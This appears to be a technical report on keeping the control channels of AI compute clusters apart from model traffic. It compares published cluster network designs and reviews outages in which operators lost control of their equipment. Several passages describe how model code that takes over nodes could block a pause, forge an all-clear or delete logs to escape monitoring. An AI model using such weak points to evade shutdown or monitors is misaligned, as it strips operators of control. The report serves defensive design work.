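# Separating safety-critical control networks from model traffic in AI compute clusters

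## What is a control channel, and what is it kept apart from?

A control channel is a network path that carries commands to the machines that run AI models, or safety reports back from them. Operators need these channels to watch, pause and switch off the hundreds or thousands of networked computers that run a large model. A control channel is safety-critical if its loss or corruption would stop operators from detecting or halting harmful activity. Operators can keep such channels apart from the models' traffic by using different cables, ports and switches (physical separation), or by configuring equipment that both kinds of traffic share (logical separation).

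The amount of traffic in a large training job shows why operators would keep a control channel separate from it. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) describes a job that ran for 46 days on 768 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The job split each copy of a 20-billion-parameter model across 16 GPUs and trained 48 copies side by side. After every round, the copies have to exchange gradients, the corrections each copy has calculated for the model's parameters. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) puts this exchange at 102 megabytes a round for an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters, or four bytes per parameter. At the same rate, each GPU in IBM's job would have about 5 gigabytes to share each round.

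Suppose an operator sees something alarming in such a job and orders a pause. The order may be only a few hundred bytes, but if it has to use the links that the gradients are filling, it queues with them, and a switch whose memory is full will drop it. The sender then has to detect the loss and resend the order. Even if the order gets through, working software on each of the job's 96 machines has to carry it out. If the problem is that the model's code has taken over some of those machines, the software on them may no longer do so.

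### The parts of a cluster

Each computer in a cluster is a node. In IBM's clusters, a node holds eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors that run the operating system. Network cards connect the node to its cables. In training clusters, these cards also copy data directly from one node's memory to another's, with little work by the processors. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that this technique is used because ordinary networking software struggles to fill links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second.

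The cables run to switches, which pass each packet of data towards its destination inside a network. Routers do the same between networks. A fabric is a set of switches and links that serves one purpose. Addresses come in blocks called subnets, and a router or filter can use a single rule to keep everything in one subnet away from everything in another. A virtual LAN, or VLAN, uses labels on packets to make one physical switch act like several.

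Two further parts, the scheduler and the baseboard management controller (BMC), are the usual ways to stop a job. The scheduler is the program that starts and ends jobs and decides which nodes run them. In NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD clusters, it runs on head nodes, which also store the operating systems for all the other nodes and collect measurements from those nodes. The BMC is a small computer on a server's board that can power the server on or off, or reinstall it, whatever the main system is doing. *Out-of-Band Management (OOBM)*, a glossary entry from the vendor HPE, describes the BMC as working separately from the server's processor and operating system.

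An order sent through the scheduler lets a job stop cleanly, but only if the node's operating system still works. An order sent through the BMC works even if the operating system doesn't, but it destroys whatever the node had not yet saved, which could include evidence. On one of IBM's clusters, jobs saved their state every few hours, so a power cut could erase that much work.

### The messages at issue

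Five kinds of message need protection.

| Channel | What travels on it | What operators lose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause and power-off commands | Orders to schedulers, to software on the nodes, or to BMCs | The means to halt a job |
| Withdrawal of credentials | Notices that a key, password or access token no longer counts | The means to cut a job off from other systems |
| Monitors' alerts | Warnings that a model or its code has done something suspicious | Early warning |
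| Activity logs | Records of actions, tool calls and network connections | Evidence, and the list of what to shut down |
| Replication traffic | Copies of state between the servers that handle the rest | Agreement about what someone has ordered, and survival when a server fails |

The entries in the table depend on one another in ways the table doesn't show. For example, a stop command can depend on logs. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, sets out a shutdown procedure for tests of AI agents, which are models that plan and act through software tools. Stopping the agent isn't enough, because it may have launched programs, delegated work or scheduled tasks for later. Lu's shutdown controller therefore uses records of everything the agent started to find and cancel related tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. If the records have gaps, the controller may have to stop unrelated work as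 well.

Alerts are similarly tied to commands, because losing them can trigger a shutdown. Lu's rule is that a test must stop once evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing in October 2026, and these also call for shutdown policies for monitor outages. Under such a rule, reports lost on an overloaded link between monitor and operator could shut down a healthy job.

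Credentials are on the list because an agent can act beyond the machine it runs on. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop doubted whether isolating a single host would contain an agent with access to many tools and services. It also says that the workshop's report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention.

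Replication traffic is the easiest of the five to overlook because no operator sends it by hand. Operators run schedulers and other control servers in groups so that one failure does not leave the cluster without control. In IBM's scheduler, for example, a standby host takes over when the managing host becomes unavailable. The standby needs a copy of the first host's state, and in many designs a decision takes effect only when a quorum, the majority of the servers, has accepted it. Servers that cannot exchange replication traffic may be unable to issue a stop order, even if their links to the nodes are good.

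Much control traffic is not safety-critical. Firmware updates and routine temperature readings often share networks with safety-critical traffic, but a cluster can go a day without either.

### How model-facing traffic differs

Model-facing traffic is everything a model or its code can send, receive or influence. It includes the training exchange, inference requests (the questions users send to a finished model), tool calls (a model's requests to run a program or fetch a page) and the data that comes back.

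Model traffic needs far more bandwidth than control traffic. A node in IBM's newer cluster has eight 400-gigabit-per-second ports for traffic between GPUs and one 1-gigabit-per-second port for management, a bandwidth ratio of 3,200 to 1. Dell Technologies also specifies 1-gigabit links for management in its AI design, and a stop command needs only a tiny fraction of that capacity.

A late gradient leaves expensive chips idle, which is why engineers spend years tuning networks to deliver gradients quickly, while a late stop command lets the harmful activity continue. When a person gives the order, a few milliseconds of network delay matter little because people take minutes. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) tries to shorten the human delay by having a member of the technical staff who wants a pause go through only one appointed contact, though longer pauses would need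 more senior approval. But participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may outpace human responders, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports, and the agencies' practices call for automatic shutdown of the affected runs. Network delay matters more when software gives the order, because there is no longer a wait of minutes for a person to act.

The most important difference for security is who can influence the traffic. A job's code chooses what it sends to other nodes, but it should not influence what the scheduler or a BMC receives. Logs and alerts travel on a control channel but quote what the model wrote or did, so the model has some influence over their content even if the channel has its own cable. According to the summary in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies' practices call for operators to treat the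 outputs they monitor as possible attacks on the monitors.

### Planes and bands

Network engineers divide a network's work into planes, and their term "control plane" can mislead people reading about AI safety. In the definitions compiled for an internet research group in *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), the data plane (or forwarding plane) handles packets, the control plane determines where they should go, and the management plane monitors, configures and maintains the devices. A "control plane" in a switch manual therefore refers to routing, not to a way of stopping a model.

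Cloud products use "control plane" more loosely. IBM's administrators assemble clusters through what it calls its cloud control plane, and in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, the control plane includes the scheduler. In this report, the management plane is the set of systems that configure, power, update and repair machines and switches, so a power-off command belongs to it. A pause sent through the scheduler doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The term "control channel" covers both commands.

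The terms in-band and out-of-band describe the path that management traffic takes. In-band management uses the same network or host system as the workload, while out-of-band management uses a path meant to work when that network or host system is down. In IBM's newer cluster, the in-band network carries monitoring and scheduling messages, and the out-of-band network is used only to manage the equipment. A pause sent through the scheduler there would go in-band, while a power-off sent through the BMC would go out-of-band. The pause would be in-band because it relies on the node's operating system, even though it would not compete with the gradients, which have their own fabric.

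An "out-of-band" control path is meant to survive certain failures, but the term doesn't specify how the path is wired or what it shares with other networks. Omnia's *Network Topologies*, a manual page for a cluster-deployment toolkit, describes one layout with dedicated BMC connections and another, for sites short of network ports, in which the BMC and administration networks share them. *An Autonomic Control Plane (ACP)*, by Eckert, Behringer and Bjarnason, defines a "virtual out-of-band channel" that runs encrypted over the network it helps to manage.

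### Congestion, dependency and intrusion

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls the shutdown of AI systems confined to data centres "relatively technically straightforward". That is fair if the operator cuts power to the whole building. An operator who wants to stop one job, keep the evidence and leave other users' jobs running needs to get a message to particular machines. Separation is meant to protect that message from three failures.

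Congestion delays commands. Training traffic is prone to congestion because it comes in bursts of a few very large flows. Switches commonly choose each flow's route by a fixed calculation on its addresses, and *RDMACell* (2026) explains that this easily piles large flows onto the same links. A command can therefore meet a full link while the network has spare capacity elsewhere. The wait at a single switch is short. The switch in the 2024 traffic measurements had 64 megabytes of memory and 100-gigabit ports, so a packet behind a full memory would wait about five milliseconds. A lost packet causes a longer delay, because TCP, the usual internet transport protocol, waits before resending and doubles the wait after each failure. IBM's engineers gave gradient traffic its own queue and had switches warn senders to slow down before packets were lost, which reduces the problem but does not remove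 it. NVIDIA gives storage a separate fabric because storage traffic would otherwise slow communication between nodes.

Dependency means that the command needs something that has failed. Eckert and Behringer (2018), in *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity*, describe this problem in telecoms and company networks. Engineers manage a network through the network itself, so a faulty change can cut off the connection they need to undo it. Bringing up new equipment poses the same problem, because engineers must configure every device along the path before they can reach the next one. "No amount of bandwidth helps if management access depends on the failed route," says Rampour, who works for a seller of out-of-band equipment and so has an interest in the point.

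Intrusion means that the workload, or anyone who has taken it over, reaches or forges the command. Code that can reach a control channel might block a pause, send a false all-clear or delete the log entries that would have triggered an alert. If it could command BMCs, it could reinstall the software on the machines around it. The agencies tell operators to design controls expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs.

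Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved or make them worse. A dedicated cable prevents congestion, but the control channel still depends on the main network if the control server looks up its targets in a directory there. A VLAN can keep a job's packets out of the control channel, but it still fails if the switch they share fails. Strict login checks guard against intrusion, but they add a dependency if they run on a server that is unreachable when the main network fails.

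Public documents seldom describe a network built to carry AI safety commands. IBM, NVIDIA and Dell describe management networks that such commands could use. Lu asks for a separate monitoring channel but does not specify whether it should have its own cables, and the National Law Review summary of the agencies' practices does not specify which network would carry the shutdown order. The network isolation in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is mainly meant to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. One exception is *Guillotine* (2025), a research proposal in which a control console exchanges regular signals with the machines and can have their cables physically disconnected. Most of the evidence on how well a stop command would work therefore comes from networks built for other purposes in ordinary data centres, telecoms and nuclear plants.

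## Which networks does a large AI cluster have today?

A large AI cluster usually has two to five networks. Operators nearly always give the traffic between GPUs its own cables and switches, but they handle management traffic in very different ways. In several published designs, a pause command sent through the scheduler shares a network with user logins, file transfers or internet traffic, and only the power-off command has its own port.

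### NVIDIA's SuperPOD, port by port

The DGX SuperPOD is a reference design: NVIDIA publishes the plans and customers adapt them. In its reference architecture for GB200 chips, NVIDIA (2025) arranges the machines in units of eight racks. Each rack has 72 GPUs in 18 trays, and each tray is a node with four GPUs. A tray has four kinds of connection:

- Connectors at the back lead to NVLink, a network that joins the 72 GPUs of a rack and gives each of them 1.8 terabytes per second.
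- Four 400-gigabit ports lead to the compute fabric, which carries traffic between racks. It uses InfiniBand, a networking technology common in supercomputers.
- Four 200-gigabit Ethernet ports sit on two data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with processors of their own. Two of the ports carry storage traffic and the other two belong to the in-band network.
- A management port connects the tray's BMC to the out-of-band network through 1-gigabit switches. The DPUs have BMCs too, and these join the same network.

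NVLink and the compute fabric are physically separate from everything else. The out-of-band network is only partly so, although NVIDIA lists it as a separate physical fabric. The BMCs plug into their own switches, but those switches connect to a pair of larger ones that also carry the storage and in-band traffic for the unit's 576 GPUs. On the larger switches, the out-of-band network is a VXLAN, a virtual network that switches create by wrapping each packet in a second, labelled packet. A power-off command from the management servers therefore crosses switches where only configuration separates it from checkpoints and user traffic, then reaches the tray on its own cable.

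NVIDIA's requirements list BMCs among the devices that "should be physically isolated from system users", but NVIDIA describes the finished network as relying on "logical network separation".

For the newer B300 chips, NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* lists a compute fabric, a storage fabric and an Ethernet fabric, and puts the in-band and out-of-band networks on the Ethernet fabric as two segments of "a common physical network". The GB200 architecture merged storage with the in-band network to save money, but the B300 design gives storage its own switches, so checkpoints no longer pass through the equipment that carries commands. However, NVIDIA's *Overview* of the GB200 system describes a dedicated InfiniBand fabric for storage, so an operator can't tell from the product name which networks share a switch.

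NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a second version of the B300 design that also uses Ethernet for the compute fabric. Each GPU has two 400-gigabit links into two sets of switches that are not connected to each other. If a switch fails, the job continues at half its bandwidth. The BMC, however, has only one port, which connects to the shared Ethernet.

#### Where a pause, an alert and a log would go

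NVIDIA runs Slurm, a widely used scheduler, on the in-band network, so a pause command sent through Slurm would travel on that network. A power-off command would travel on the out-of-band network, which carries all traffic in IPMI, the standard protocol for commanding BMCs. The power-off command may still depend on the in-band network at its start, because the management software in the GB200 design reaches the BMCs through a dedicated segment of that network.

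Cluster logs go in-band to a shared file store, which also holds users' home directories and the files that groups of management servers share. A monitor's alert about a model would probably go in-band too, but this is an inference, since NVIDIA describes monitoring of the hardware and not of what models do. A BMC's warning about a failing part would go out-of-band, which is also an inference.

The in-band network is also the nodes' route to the internet. If a model on a SuperPOD calls a tool that fetches a web page, the request would leave the node through the same ports that receive pause commands (inferred). The design separates commands from gradients, but the operator has to add filters to separate them from tool calls.

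### Variations on the same layout

IBM built Blue Vela, the newer of its two clusters, from an earlier SuperPOD design. It began to come online in April 2024, so its equipment is now old, but its four networks match those of the B300 design. Gershon and colleagues report that the in-band network runs at 100 gigabits per second. The servers that run the scheduler have four links of that speed, while each GPU node has two 25-gigabit links. IBM calls the in-band and out-of-band networks dedicated, and they have separate ports on every server. IBM doesn't describe the switches above those ports, so the two networks may still meet at a higher layer, as they do in NVIDIA's current design.

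Alerts about Blue Vela's machines travel over the in-band network, as a pause does, and an alert about a model presumably would too. IBM keeps 30 days of measurements in the cluster and sends older ones to storage in its public cloud. It also copies sensitive records to a central logging system for internal audits. Such a copy would probably leave the cluster over the in-band network's external connection, though IBM doesn't specify the route.

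Smaller clusters often merge some of these networks. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster with two physically separate networks, one for traffic between GPUs and the other for datasets, checkpoints and cluster management. Pause commands, alerts and log copies would all use the second network (inferred). That network gives each node about 200 gigabits per second to storage, so a node would take about 40 seconds to write a one-terabyte checkpoint, and a pause command sent during that time could queue behind it.

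In the cluster described in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), storage traffic and traffic between nodes share a 100-gigabit InfiniBand network, while node management uses a separate 1-gigabit Ethernet network. A burst of checkpoint writes would therefore slow the training job but not delay management commands.

Separate cables keep traffic apart only until they reach a shared machine. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (Iyer, 2026) describes a university testbed of two desktop machines with a direct fibre link for gradients and a separate interface for remote administration. The training software runs in a container, which normally limits what a program can see of its host. Iyer gave the container access to the host's network so that it could use the fibre link, but that setting normally exposes the host's other interfaces too, including the one for administration.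 A cluster of any size has the same problem if a job can use every network card on its node.

### Front-end and back-end networks at Meta

Companies that run very large data centres often speak of front-end and back-end networks. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), which explains a new networking standard for AI and supercomputing, defines the back end as the fast network between GPUs and other accelerators. The front end is the ordinary data-centre network, which carries both internal traffic and traffic to the outside world. The standard allows both to run on the same physical equipment, so a cluster with a front end and a back end may not have separate cables for each.

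*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's dedicated back end for GPU training, which uses RoCE, a method of copying data directly between machines' memories over Ethernet. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a later extension of this network across several buildings, with special training switches at every level, so that more than 100,000 GPUs can share one fabric. A pause command, an alert or a log copy would most likely use Meta's front end, but this is an inference from the general definition of a front end, because both papers are about training traffic.

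On the back end, Meta's engineers first tried a standard method in which switches and network cards slow senders down when links fill up. They then moved congestion management to the collective library, the software that GPUs use to exchange data during training. A stop command on that network would have to rely on software inside the training job to leave room for it, so an operator would want to keep commands off the back end (inferred).

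### Isambard-AI: separation by label and login

Isambard-AI is a British national supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 GPUs. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods described its design in *Isambard-AI* in April 2024, before most of the machine existed. Each node has four 200-gigabit ports on Slingshot, a network made by HPE. Slingshot divides users into virtual networks and labels each packet with the one it belongs to. The hardware does not carry packets between virtual networks, and users can't see or change the labels. The separation is logical, but it doesn't depend on software that a user's job could alter.

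Management commands are protected differently. Administrators send them as requests to a gateway, which checks an encrypted token before passing them on. A token can permit as little as one type of request about one type of object, and administrators can audit access to every management service. The designers accepted that this departed from firewalled network segments, some of which they thought would slow the machine or hinder new technology.

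Pausing Isambard-AI would therefore mean sending a request to Slurm or the management services (inferred). Alerts and logs would probably pass through the same management services, which include a monitoring system. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe who may send a command in much more detail than which cable carries it. As with any strict login check, a failure of the gateway or the login service could block a legitimate stop order. Administrators can reach the storage servers only through two dedicated ports, which is an exception to the general approach.

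### Thomson: control services and GPUs at different companies

Thomson Reuters trained its Thomson models in 2026 on at most 368 GPUs at a time. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform divided into three clusters. The first holds the control services and permanent records at the company's main cloud provider. The second holds the GPUs at a specialised provider, which the company can replace when it finds capacity elsewhere. The third, next to the control services, runs code that models write during evaluations.

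A pause command would have to travel from the first provider to the second, and alerts and logs about training would travel back (inferred). A power-off would probably need the GPU provider's own management system, because a customer seldom has direct access to BMCs in someone else's data centre. The advantage over the SuperPOD is that code that takes over a GPU node isn't on the same local network as the control servers. The disadvantage is that every command depends on a long-distance link and a second company.

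Chen and colleagues call the evaluation cluster air-gapped, which strictly means that it has no network connection. However, the programs that run the evaluations are on the main cluster and have to send tasks to the sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code) and collect the results, so there must be some controlled path between the two clusters. More specifically, Chen and colleagues claim that the sandboxes cannot reach the internet or internal systems. Models also run some commands on the training cluster itself, in a smaller sandbox with no network access.

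Other developers run model-written code in different places. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on NVIDIA's GB300 racks and running sandboxes in a separate fleet of more than 20 clusters at two cloud companies. The service in *Sandman* (2026) runs the code on the training cluster's general-purpose nodes. That code has full administrator rights within its container, and it shares the cluster's internal network and name lookup service with other workloads. Requests to create sandboxes also go through the same Kubernetes server that manages the other workloads. A stop order sent through Kubernetes would have to go through that server too (inferred), and a flood of sandbox requests could delay it even if the network were not congested.

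Thomson Reuters' in-house platform for serving models has 11 clusters. Some run the models, while others check and route requests and carry out agents' tool calls. An operator could also intervene at the routing clusters, by refusing requests and tool calls there without sending any command to the GPUs (inferred). That would cut users off from a model and keep an agent from acting through the tools that run there.

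### The networks compared

In the table, "own ports" means that a network has separate sockets on each machine. The network may still share some switches with other networks.

| Cluster and network | Speed | What it carries | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPOD GB200: NVLink | 1.8 TB/s per GPU | Exchange within a rack | Physical |
| SuperPOD GB200: compute | 400 Gb/s per GPU | Exchange between racks | Physical |
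| SuperPOD GB200: storage | 2 × 200 Gb/s per node | Datasets, checkpoints | Own ports, then logical |
| SuperPOD GB200: in-band | 2 × 200 Gb/s per node | Scheduling, logs, user access, internet | Own ports, then logical |
| SuperPOD GB200: out-of-band | 1 Gb/s per port | BMC commands, switch and power management | Own ports and first switches, then logical |
| SuperPOD B300: compute | 2 × 400 Gb/s per GPU in the Ethernet version | Exchange between nodes | Physical |
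| SuperPOD B300: storage | Over 40 GB/s per node in the Ethernet version | Datasets, checkpoints | Physical |
| SuperPOD B300: in-band and out-of-band | Out-of-band uses the same 1 Gb/s switches as GB200 | As for GB200 | Logical from each other on shared switches |
| IBM Blue Vela: compute | 8 × 400 Gb/s per node | Exchange between nodes | Physical |
| IBM Blue Vela: storage | 2 × 400 Gb/s per node | Datasets, checkpoints | Physical |
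| IBM Blue Vela: in-band | 100 Gb/s, with 2 × 25 Gb/s per GPU node | Scheduling, monitoring | Own ports; upper switches unspecified |
| IBM Blue Vela: out-of-band | 1 Gb/s per node | Server, switch and power management | Own ports; upper switches unspecified |
| AMD cluster: training | Unspecified | Exchange between nodes | Physical |
| AMD cluster: general | About 200 Gb/s per node | Datasets, checkpoints, management | Physical from training only |
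| Meta: back end | Unspecified | Exchange between GPUs | Physical |
| Meta: front end | Unspecified | Other traffic, including commands (inferred) | Separate from the back end |
| Isambard-AI: Slingshot | 4 × 200 Gb/s per node | Users' jobs | Logical, enforced by hardware |
| Isambard-AI: management services | Unspecified | Commands, monitoring | Login checks; cables unspecified |
| Thomson: GPU cluster | Unspecified | Training exchange | Different provider from the control services |
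| Thomson: evaluation cluster | No route out | Model-written code | Separate cluster |

### Why operators split the networks

Most of the stated reasons for separating the networks concern speed. According to Meta (2024), distributed training strains a data-centre network more than other work does. NVIDIA and the builders of the AMD cluster both moved storage off the compute fabric so that storage traffic wouldn't slow training. Meta also wanted engineers to be able to rebuild the training network on its own schedule, because AI hardware changes quickly from one generation to the next (abstract reprinted by Paper Digest, 2026).

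Much of the remaining separation between networks is there to help with repairs. NVIDIA's out-of-band network connects to the management ports of the switches in the compute fabric, so engineers can fix that fabric without sending commands through it. Thomson Reuters separated its routing clusters from its model clusters so that a fault in one would have fewer effects on the other, and found that this also made faults easier to diagnose.

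When designers mention security, they are usually thinking of human intruders. NVIDIA keeps ordinary users off the out-of-band ports because those users never need access to them. Isambard-AI belongs to a national programme that lists AI safety research as a priority, but its designers name sponsored hackers and corporate spies as the threats.

Thomson's evaluation cluster comes closest to a network split made for AI safety. Chen and colleagues isolated it to protect their platform and outside networks from the code that models under test write and run there. They isolated evaluations most strictly and left the training cluster, where the model's weights are changing, with an ordinary connection to its control services.

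## What has happened when control traffic shared a network?

Operators of large networks have lost control of their own equipment for hours because their commands shared something with other traffic. Six incidents between 2003 and 2024 show how this happens, each documented by the operator or a regulator. One was at an AI company, two at internet companies, one at a telecoms company and two at nuclear plants. In four, a separate network would probably have preserved control or restored it sooner. The exceptions were at Facebook, where the separate management network failed along with the main one, and at OpenAI, where engineers could not get commands into overloaded control servers.

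The table sorts the incidents by the three failures that separation should prevent: congestion, dependency and intrusion.

| Incident | Kind of failure | What control or monitoring shared | Time without normal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11 December 2024 | Congestion and dependency | Control servers | 80 minutes until the first cluster recovered, over 4 hours until the last |
| Google Cloud, 2 June 2019 | Congestion | Links between data centres | Tools impaired; 76 minutes to find the cause |
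| Browns Ferry, 19 August 2006 | Congestion | Plant network | Unspecified |
| Facebook, 4 October 2021 | Dependency | Backbone and name lookup; out-of-band failure unexplained | About 6 hours for the whole outage |
| Rogers, 8 July 2022 | Dependency | Core network | Several hours; about 14 hours to find the cause |
| Davis-Besse, 25 January 2003 | Intrusion, then congestion | Plant and company networks | 4 hours 50 minutes for the safety display |

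### Congestion at OpenAI, Google and Browns Ferry

OpenAI runs hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, in which administrators' commands go through a set of control servers. On the afternoon of 11 December 2024, it rolled out a service to collect more detailed measurements of those servers. According to OpenAI's account of the resulting outage, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, a configuration mistake made every node send the servers requests that took a lot of work to process, and more in larger clusters. With thousands of nodes doing this at once, the control servers failed in most of the large clusters. OpenAI had seen no problem when it tried the service on a test cluster, because the fault appeared only above a certain cluster size.

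The overload also disabled name lookup, which programs use to find each other's addresses, because it depended on the control servers. Nodes stored recent answers for up to 20 minutes, so services kept working at first and the rollout continued. As the stored answers expired, programs sent more lookups, which added to the load.

Engineers knew the cause at 3:16 pm, three minutes after the first alerts. They only had to remove the new service, but that required a command to the control servers, which were too busy to accept it. OpenAI calls this the "locked out effect". To get around it, engineers did three things at the same time. They shrank clusters to reduce the number of requests, blocked access to the administrative interface to stop new resource-intensive requests, and gave the control servers more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm.

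Monitoring traffic, not model traffic, locked the engineers out. A dedicated control network would have carried both the measurements and the engineers' fix to the same overloaded servers. OpenAI lacked reserved capacity on those servers and acknowledged that it had no mechanism to guarantee access under such a load. It promised to give engineers emergency access, roll out changes more slowly with better checks on cluster health, test services without the control servers, and make its services less dependent on those servers.

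A pause sent through Kubernetes that afternoon would have met the same obstacle as the fix (inferred). Models that were already running could have continued for a while, because Kubernetes lets workloads keep running when its control servers fail. That helps customers during an outage, but it means losing the control servers doesn't stop a model. A power-off sent through the BMCs might still have worked, but OpenAI's account doesn't cover them.

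Google's outage of 2 June 2019 is a simpler case of full links. At 11:45 am, automated maintenance in one location stopped programs there and in several other locations that decide how traffic crosses Google's network. Google Cloud (2019) attributed this to two misconfigurations and a software bug. Google ran several copies of these programs in each location, under separate managers, so that losing one copy wouldn't matter, but the maintenance software could stop them all, which made it a common cause of failure.

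The network kept its existing routes for several minutes, as its designers intended. Then some locations stopped announcing routes to each other, and the remaining links filled up. One region lost up to 33 percent of its packets, and customers' machines in four others became inaccessible.

Alerts reached engineers within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools used the same congested network, and some of them failed. The engineers' backup plans, which included travelling to secure facilities and lowering the priority of less important traffic, took time to carry out. They found the cause and stopped the maintenance software at 1:01 pm. By then the routing programs had lost their configuration data, so engineers also had to rebuild and redistribute it. Full service returned at 4:10 pm.

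Google's experience suggests that network priorities may not protect a stop command. Data Center Frontier quotes Google as saying that its network had dropped large, less urgent flows to preserve small, urgent ones. A stop command is small and urgent, so an operator would want the network to preserve it in the same way. But the repair tools failed, and Google didn't explain why. They may have needed to move a lot of data, or nobody may have assigned their traffic to the protected group.

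Google said it would make its software reject maintenance requests of this kind, keep the network running longer on old routes, and store the configuration so that engineers wouldn't need to rebuild it. It expected the stored configuration to cut recovery time by a factor of about ten. It also promised to review and test its emergency tools, but its published list of changes doesn't include a separate network for them.

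At Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, the devices that received the traffic were the weak point. On 19 August 2006, Unit 3 was running at 40 percent power when it lost both pumps that circulate water through the reactor. Plant procedures required operators to shut the reactor down by hand, because high power with low flow can make the core unstable. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007), the computers that controlled the pumps' speed had stopped responding because of excessive traffic on the plant's network.

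Any device on such a network has to read every broadcast packet, even those meant for other devices. Too many packets can delay the device's response to new commands or make it lock up. The network at Browns Ferry ran at only 10 megabits per second, but tests at the plant confirmed that it could carry enough traffic to disable the pump controllers.

Operators restored the pumps by switching the controllers' power off and on, resetting the controllers and restarting the drives. The NRC doesn't specify how long this took. Before the reactor restarted, the plant disconnected the controllers from the network, and it did the same at Unit 2. It also developed firewalls to limit traffic to vulnerable devices.

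Investigators never conclusively established where the excess traffic came from, as the NRC (2007) confirmed in a letter to Congress. The agency ruled out a cyberattack because the network had no connection outside the plant and the controllers had no remote access. The Register (2007) identified a controller in the plant's water-treatment system as the apparent source. That controller failed at the same time as the pump controllers, but information from its manufacturer suggested that the failure was probably a symptom of the excess traffic.

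Isolation from the outside world did not protect the pumps because so many devices inside the plant shared one network. The reactor's safety systems still worked as designed. NRC rules require that credible failures in other systems not stop safety systems from working, so the plant could shut down safely even without the pumps.

An out-of-band network in an AI cluster could have a similar weakness (inferred). Its links are typically 100 times as fast as those at Browns Ferry, so they could carry much more unwanted traffic to the BMCs. Modern switches reduce the risk by sending most packets only to their destination, but broadcasts still reach every device on a local network. An operator who relies on BMCs to stop models would need to know how the BMCs behave in a flood of packets.

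### Dependency at Facebook and Rogers

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. A command meant to measure available capacity cut all of the backbone's connections. Facebook had a program to check for dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

The disconnection then caused a second failure. Facebook's name servers were designed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres, on the assumption that their own connections were faulty. They all withdrew at once, although they were still working. Measurements in *Facebook Outage Analysis*, published by ThousandEyes, which sells network monitoring, support Facebook's account that the backbone failed before name lookup.

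Because of the two failures, engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and many of their repair tools didn't work without name lookup. Facebook (2021) adds that its out-of-band access was also down, but doesn't explain why. The out-of-band network may have used the backbone for part of its route, or it may have had its own cables but needed name lookup or a login server that was unreachable. Each explanation would call for a different fix, so designers can learn less from this failure than they need to. When Communications of the ACM asked about the faulty checking program, a Facebook spokesman said the company had nothing to add to its published account.

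Engineers regained control by going to the data centres. Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify even with physical access, which slowed them down. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes* puts the whole outage at about six hours, but Facebook doesn't specify how much of that time engineers were locked out. Restoring service was also delicate because power use had fallen by tens of megawatts in individual data centres, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused more crashes. Earlier drills had prepared staff for this.

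Facebook promised more testing and drills, including simulations of a lost backbone, but announced no change to its out-of-band network. It also defended the strict security that had slowed its engineers, arguing that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That argument is harder to defend if a slower recovery delays the shutdown of a harmful model. Such a model might keep running during the outage, because a training job inside one data centre could continue without the backbone (inferred).

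Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, also lost access to its own network equipment when its main network failed, and its case is much better documented. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), commissioned by Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, describes how staff deleted a filter from some routers at 4:43 am on 8 July 2022 while tidying up their configuration. Those routers then sent the core routers more routing information than they could process. The core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and they crashed within 15 minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call emergency services. Rogers took about 26 hours to restore service fully.

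The change was the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade. Rogers first rated the upgrade high risk, but its risk-assessment program reduced the rating to low because the earlier phases had gone well. As a result, staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from senior colleagues.

Rogers' management network relied on its core network, so staff working remotely couldn't use it when the core failed. The company's operations centre had no backup connection from another provider. Staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, so they struggled to reach each other. They took just over two hours to get to the operations centre. Almost five hours passed before Rogers sent competitors' SIM cards to its remote sites.

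Engineers initially had no access to the crashed routers' error logs. Rogers had made several changes that night, and the engineers first tried to reverse the wrong one. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Xona Partners concluded that the dependent management network prolonged the outage, but the published review doesn't estimate how much of the delay it caused. The missing logs, poor communication and multiple changes all contributed. A separate management network would have shortened the outage but not prevented it.

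The routers also lacked automatic rollback, which restores a router's previous configuration if an engineer loses access before confirming a change. Xona Partners could not determine whether this would have helped.

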